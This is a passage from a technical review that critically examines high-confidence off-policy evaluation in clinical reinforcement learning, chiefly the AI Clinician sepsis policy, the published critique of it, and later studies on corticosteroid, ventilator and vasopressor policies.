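The method assumes that, once we know the outcome, the current state and the treatment, the next state doesn't help predict whether the hospital recorded the outcome. It also assumes that the next state is informative about the outcome. These assumptions are reasonable for a patient who skips a questionnaire but still has blood tests. The method doesn't help with a patient who moves away, because the next state is missing too.

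### Changes over time and between hospitals

Pooling records from different years can make the date a confounder. Suppose doctors gave a drug that has no effect to 20% of patients in an earlier period, when 70% of patients survived, and to 80% in a later one, when better nursing had raised survival to 80%. If each period supplies half the records, 78% of treated patients survived, compared with 72% of untreated ones, so always treating looks better than the actual overall survival rate of 75%.

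Adding the period to the state fixes this, but it leaves fewer comparable patients for each treatment in each period. Dropping the older records is simpler. Rhee dropped them because the 2018 guideline had changed how Korean doctors treated stroke. A policy trained on earlier patients matched only 65.4% of doctors' treatment choices after the change. That figure is weak evidence of a shift by itself, since policies trained on all years matched 62% to 72% of doctors' choices.

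Differences between hospitals cause the same problem if the state does not identify the hospital. They can also make the wrong hospitals look most in need of improvement. Across the 20 stroke centres, the learned policy's estimated advantage tended to be larger where doctors agreed with it less (a correlation of −0.50), so those centres appeared to have the most to gain from following it. The correlation was close to zero when Rhee used the adjusted reward.

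## Clinical studies that reported high-confidence results

The best-known medical use of a high-confidence bound is the evaluation of the AI Clinician, a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the value of its treatment choices was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". Whether "reliably" is justified depends on how they calculated the bound.

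### How the AI Clinician passed its test

Komorowski and colleagues learned the policy from 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at one Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US hospitals. In both datasets, they described each patient by 48 variables in four-hour steps, for up to 72 hours. They clustered these descriptions into 750 states and combined five levels of each treatment into the usual 25 actions. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, discounted by 1% per step.

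To learn a policy, they counted how often each action led from one state to another in 80% of the Boston admissions. They then calculated which treatment choices would give the highest expected return in the resulting model. They applied weighted importance sampling (WIS) to the other 20% and used the bootstrap to get a 95% lower bound. They did this 500 times, with different random selections and groupings of patients, and kept the policy with the highest lower bound.

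The paper describes WIS as a type of HCOPE, but the bound came from the bootstrap, so its error rate is only approximate.

After only a few of the 500 attempts, the best lower bound on the AI policy's value was above the upper bound on the value of clinicians' treatment. A figure caption describes the improvement as guaranteed, within the accepted risk. In the second dataset, the median bootstrap estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for clinicians. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Clinicians gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy recommended them 30% of the time.

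### What a value of 84.5 would mean

These values can be converted back into death rates. The average Boston trajectory had about 14 steps, so after discounting, the typical return was about 87 for a survivor and −87 for a patient who died. In the second dataset, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. If these patients' trajectories were similar in length, the value of clinicians' treatment should be about 59, close to the estimate of 56.9.

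By the same arithmetic, the AI policy's value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 2%. To reach that rate, changing the doses of two familiar treatments would have to prevent nearly nine in ten deaths. Komorowski and colleagues themselves wrote that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed.

More likely, a few survivors had most of the weight. A survivor whose record spans all 18 steps of the 72-hour window has a return of 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3. The lower quartile of the bootstrap estimates was also 84.3, as expected if such patients had nearly all the weight in many resamples. Sun and Tang later saw the same pattern in their own sepsis policies.

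### Checking the procedure against the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the policy was fixed before anyone looked at the test data. Choosing the best of 500 lower bounds in the Boston data violates this condition. A Bonferroni correction for 500 tests would require the 0.01th percentile of the bootstrap estimates, and even 2,000 resamples are too few to estimate it.

The test on other hospitals avoids this fault because Komorowski and colleagues had already chosen the policy, so luck in the Boston patients could not affect the result. Testing on 128 hospitals is also much more demanding than testing on a random fifth of one hospital's patients, and few studies in this field have done it. But testing on new patients does not correct an error that the method makes in both groups.

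One such error could come from the clinicians' estimated action probabilities. Komorowski and colleagues checked this by keeping the AI policy fixed and estimating the clinicians' policy in 500 ways, each from a different grouping of the patients. The AI policy's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4% of cases. This test is stricter than requiring the difference to be above zero, so the AI policy did not necessarily look worse in the remaining third. But the bootstrap treats a single grouping as correct, so it leaves out a source of uncertainty that changed the conclusion a third of the time. Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledged that choosing the highest estimate had discarded the groupings that made the policy look bad.

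The states included some laboratory results that clinicians had not yet seen, because the records date each result to when staff took the sample. The estimated value is for a policy that could respond to these results, and no hospital could follow such a policy exactly.

Komorowski and colleagues reasonably tried to exclude patients whose families and doctors had decided to stop treatment, because clinicians were no longer trying to keep them alive. The records did not identify these patients, so the study excluded those who had received vasopressors, were off them when data collection ended and died within the next 24 hours. This definition depends on the death itself, so nobody could apply it to a new patient, and it removes only deaths from the data.

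Any definition will probably miss some of these patients. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that intensive-care data usually do not show whether clinicians stopped vasopressors because the patient had improved or had been switched to comfort care. It cites studies in which the share of deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%.

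The policy could recommend only actions that clinicians had taken reasonably often. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reports that clinicians chose the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. That is enough overlap for a single decision but not for a whole stay. If clinicians had a 5% chance of matching the policy at each decision, about ten of the 79,073 patients would match at all of the first three decisions, and probably none at all of the first five.

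The other departures are smaller. Each record in the Boston data is an admission, so some patients may appear more than once. The second dataset excludes readmissions. The Boston records end in 2012 and the others in 2016, and treatment has changed since then.

### The policy of giving no drugs

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) began their critique, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by noting that in most of the 500 original models, a policy of never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than clinicians' treatment. WIS estimates that policy's value using only patients who received neither drug, and they were the least ill.

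Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI policy benefited in the same way. When patients die despite the best available treatment, their deaths count against clinicians but hardly count against a policy that would have treated those patients differently.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues accepted this explanation for the no-drug policy but rejected it for their own. They wrote that the AI policy cannot be benefiting from a bias towards untreated patients, because it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give. They added that clinicians' treatment had the lowest value of the three policies, even though it is closer to giving no drugs than the AI policy is.

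This reply does not resolve the problem, because a policy's average drug recommendations do not show which patients receive weight in the estimate. Suppose that half of each batch of 1,000 patients are mildly ill, that neither clinicians nor the policy would treat them, and that 95% of them survive. For the severely ill half, the policy recommends a particular dose at each of five decisions, and clinicians choose that dose 20% of the time. On average, only 0.16 severely ill patients per batch would match the policy at all five decisions, and about 85% of batches would contain no such patient. In those batches, WIS would estimate survival at about 0.95 from untreated patients alone, although the policy treats half of all patients. Comparing this estimate with the one for clinicians' treatment doesn't help either, because every patient in the records matches the clinicians' policy and none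 is excluded.

Jeter and colleagues also built a version of the AI Clinician, using one-hour steps and 5,366 Boston patients who had all received both drugs. About 40% of these patients died. The best policy's estimated value was about 40, which corresponds to a death rate of roughly 30%. Yet the policy recommended no treatment for one patient for hours while the patient's average blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 millimetres of mercury.

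Komorowski and colleagues replied, fairly, that this was a different model trained on different patients and that one patient proves little. They also noticed that the patient's own clinicians had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little change in vasopressor dose. They suspected an outside reason for this and thought the patient perhaps did not belong in the data. That is quite plausible, but such a reason would be an unrecorded confounder, and their own much larger dataset probably contains similar patients.

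Jeter and colleagues also objected that a four-hour step can hide the drop in blood pressure that led a clinician to give a vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise.

In the reply, Komorowski and colleagues tested the fitted model by simulating 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy. Of the simulated patients, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% of the real patients. This shows that the model can reproduce the data it was fitted to, but not what would happen under different treatment, for which the model has to rely on rarer actions.

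Komorowski and colleagues defended the bootstrap by citing Hanna and colleagues and Thomas and colleagues, and wrote that it is accepted as safe enough for high-risk uses such as healthcare. But both cited groups tested their bounds in that work on simulated problems, such as mountain car, and Thomas and colleagues classed the bootstrap version of their algorithm as only semi-safe. The two sides disagreed less about whether hospitals should use the policy than the tone of their exchange suggests. Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly for patients.

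#### Lower mortality when the doses matched

The 2018 paper also offered evidence that did not involve importance weights. In the second dataset, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis*, a doctoral thesis (Komorowski, 2019), reported the same pattern in a third dataset, from the United Kingdom.

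The pattern could appear even if the recommendations had no value. For a mildly ill patient, clinicians and the policy may both choose a dose of zero, which is a perfect match. Dying patients often receive very large doses, which can differ more from the recommended dose. Since sicker patients receive more treatment almost everywhere, finding the pattern in another country adds little evidence that the recommendations are good. The measure is also crude. As the reply points out, it averages the gap over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counts as a match.

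### A corticosteroid policy chosen by its lower bound

*Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* (Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues, 2023) relied on HCOPE more explicitly. Corticosteroids are anti-inflammatory drugs that can shorten septic shock, but trials have had conflicting results on whether they save lives. The study used records of 3,051 intensive-care admissions in Amsterdam. Each day, the policy chose either no corticosteroid or one of four dose ranges.

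Bologheanu and colleagues trained the policy on 2,136 admissions, kept 610 for validation and 305 for testing, and used HCOPE to select the best model. During training, they compared the 95% lower bound on the policy's average reward with the average reward under clinicians' treatment. After 200 passes through the training data, the lower bound was higher than the clinicians' average.

This is weaker evidence than passing a single test, because Bologheanu and colleagues recalculated the bound throughout training and treated the clinicians' average as exact. The main text does not name the inequality, so readers cannot tell from it whether the bound was exact or approximate. The study also treated repeated admissions of the same patient as independent, but there were only 105.

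Overlap is a more serious concern. Patients stayed for about nine days on average, and the policy agreed with clinicians on 59% of days in the test set. If agreement were independent from day to day and everyone stayed nine days, treatment would match the policy throughout the stay for only about five of the 610 validation patients. In practice there would be more matches, because steroid treatment tends to continue from one day to the next and some stays are short, but patients with short stays would be overrepresented among them.

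In a simpler comparison using the 305 test admissions, 22.38% of patients eventually died in intensive care on days when the clinician's choice matched the policy's, compared with 28.33% on other days. The paper reports that mortality was also lower on matching days both when the policy withheld corticosteroids (25.85% against 32.22%) and when it recommended them (33.02% against 34.27%). These figures are inconsistent, because the overall rate of 22.38% cannot be lower than the rates in both subgroups.

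Bologheanu and colleagues warned that their policy would probably be biased towards withholding corticosteroids, because doctors have tended to reserve them for the sickest patients, who die more often. The policy withheld the drugs on 62% of days in the test set, compared with 52% for clinicians. The difference was most obvious in patients with septic shock, for whom guidelines suggest corticosteroids. The confounding that may have made the policy too restrictive would also make its estimated value too high.

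The anonymised records contained no clinical notes, so Bologheanu and colleagues could not account for patients whose clinicians had withdrawn life support. They also had no second hospital on which to test the policy, and said this considerably limited its clinical use.

### Later studies with intervals

Some studies report a measure of spread that readers could mistake for a confidence bound. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) learned a policy for three ventilator settings and evaluated it on 21,595 stays in one US database and 5,105 in another. It estimated mortality under the policy at 12.1% (standard deviation 3.1 percentage points) in the first database and 29.1% (standard deviation 0.9 percentage points) in the second, and concluded that the policy outperformed observed practice.

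To estimate these death rates, the researchers grouped patients by the return expected under doctors' treatment and recorded how many died in each group. They then looked up the death rate corresponding to the AI policy's expected return. But patients with high expected returns were probably less ill to begin with, so a policy with an equally high expected return would not necessarily have as low a death rate. The standard deviations do not account for this error or show how much the results depend on filled-in data. Two-thirds of patients in the larger database had missing values, and the researchers filled in 87% of the data for the typical patient in this group.

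The choice of reward can matter more than sampling error. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, policies learned with seven different rewards had estimated death rates from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for clinicians. The margin of error on each figure was at most 0.6 percentage points. A team that reported only one of these policies could seem to have strong evidence of benefit or harm, depending on which reward it chose.

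*Position* (2024), a paper calling for a critical reassessment of reinforcement learning in treatment planning, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The results varied greatly with the evaluation measure and with how the decision problem was defined, and random treatment sometimes scored higher than the learned policies.

The recent thesis *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* draws more cautious conclusions. It compared three learned policies using both WIS and fitted Q evaluation, reported substantial variability and overlapping confidence intervals, and did not identify a best policy.

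The other study, by Pei and colleagues, evaluated sepsis doses proposed by a language model and had an effective sample size of 1.9. They treat agreement between the doubly robust estimate and fitted Q evaluation as more informative than either alone. Both estimates were better for the new policy, but they differed greatly in the size of the benefit. The table shows the values from this study and the AI Clinician as death rates, calculated using the average trajectory length to allow for discounting.

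| Estimate | Recorded death rate | Implied under clinicians' treatment | Implied under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician, WIS, second dataset | 16.4% | 17% | 2% |
| Pei and colleagues, doubly robust | 15.2% | 14% | 2% |
| Pei and colleagues, fitted Q evaluation | 15.2% | 19% | 13% |

The clinicians' column is a useful check because the correct answer is known. The fitted Q evaluation estimate there was about four percentage points too high, even though the method only had to predict the results of treatment that patients actually received.

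Policies trained to imitate clinicians provide another check, since their values should be close to the clinicians' own. Pei and colleagues trained two, one with a language model and one with an ordinary neural network. The doubly robust estimates were −0.108 and −0.481, compared with 0.667 for clinicians. Both intervals were very wide, and the ordinary network's ran from −0.819 to 0.896. The main policy had a much narrower interval, from 0.762 to 0.968, although its effective sample size was lower than the ordinary network's. A narrow bootstrap interval therefore does not indicate that the records contain much relevant evidence.

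### Counting dangerous recommendations

One way to examine a policy without estimating its value is to look directly at what it recommends. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician. With expert clinicians, they defined four kinds of decision that are probably dangerous:

- giving almost no fluid and no vasopressor to a patient with very low blood pressure
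- giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient who has low blood pressure and signs of too little circulating fluid
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient who has normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid

Clinicians had made one of these dangerous decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 recorded points, or 2.2%. The AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079 of the same points. It did better than clinicians in three of the four situations, and the difference in the situation involving no fluid was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision. The retrained policy recommended 18,929 dangerous decisions, 12% fewer than clinicians had made.

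This evidence is modest but easier to trust than the estimated values, because it doesn't depend on importance weights or guesses about untried treatments. But clinicians may have had good reasons for some of the decisions, especially with dying patients whom the researchers had failed to exclude. The count also covers only situations that arose under clinicians' treatment, and the policy's choices might lead patients into different ones. The retrained policy still made thousands of recommendations that the experts considered dangerous.

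Festor and colleagues also estimated the policies' values, using 2,000 bootstrap resamples and citing the 2015 HCOPE paper. The medians were 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained version and 0 for clinicians. If the scale still ran from −100 to 100, a value of 0 would mean that about half the patients died, whereas 18.9% had died by 90 days in the Boston data for the 2018 study. The interquartile range for the original policy was 99.5 to 99.5, so the bootstrap showed almost no uncertainty in an estimate that implies nearly all patients would live.

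### Evidence from use and from trials

Festor and colleagues left field testing for later. In such a test, clinicians would see the policy's advice and decide whether to take it, a choice the bound does not address. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes a tool for clinicians, built around the AI Clinician to study how they respond to its recommendations. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) also studied the influence of such advice in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

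If clinicians accept only some of a policy's recommendations, patients are in effect treated under a different policy, which may perform much worse than the one that passed the test. Suppose a drug raises survival by 20 percentage points if a patient receives it twice and has no effect if the patient receives it once. The policy recommends it both times, and clinicians accept each recommendation independently half the time and withhold the drug otherwise. Only a quarter of patients get both doses, so survival rises by five points instead of 20.

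Randomised trials have tested the AI Clinician's general advice to shift from fluids to vasopressors. In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, Komorowski and colleagues cited a small trial whose patient outcomes all pointed towards a benefit from less fluid, and another in which earlier vasopressor treatment controlled shock more often. The larger trial by Peake and colleagues, which combined less fluid with earlier vasopressors, found no clear benefit. This result does not refute the AI Clinician, because the trial's treatment plan was far simpler than a policy with 750 states, but it also does not support the idea that the shift would prevent most sepsis deaths.

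If the estimated values were right, a trial of the policy could be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 16.4% to 2%, researchers would need about 62 patients in each group. Detecting a fall of two percentage points, which would still be an important benefit, would take about 5,100 patients in each group.

Insulin dosing would be more practical for a trial of this kind because a computer can record the probability of each dose setting and results appear within a day. But Thomas and colleagues tested their 2019 insulin algorithm only on simulated patients.

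None of these clinical studies compared a lower bound with the outcomes of patients later treated under the policy, so no one has measured how often such bounds are too high in medicine. In the closest comparisons, Raghu and colleagues tested point estimates on two groups of sepsis patients, and Kallus and Zhou checked hormone-therapy policies against a randomised trial.
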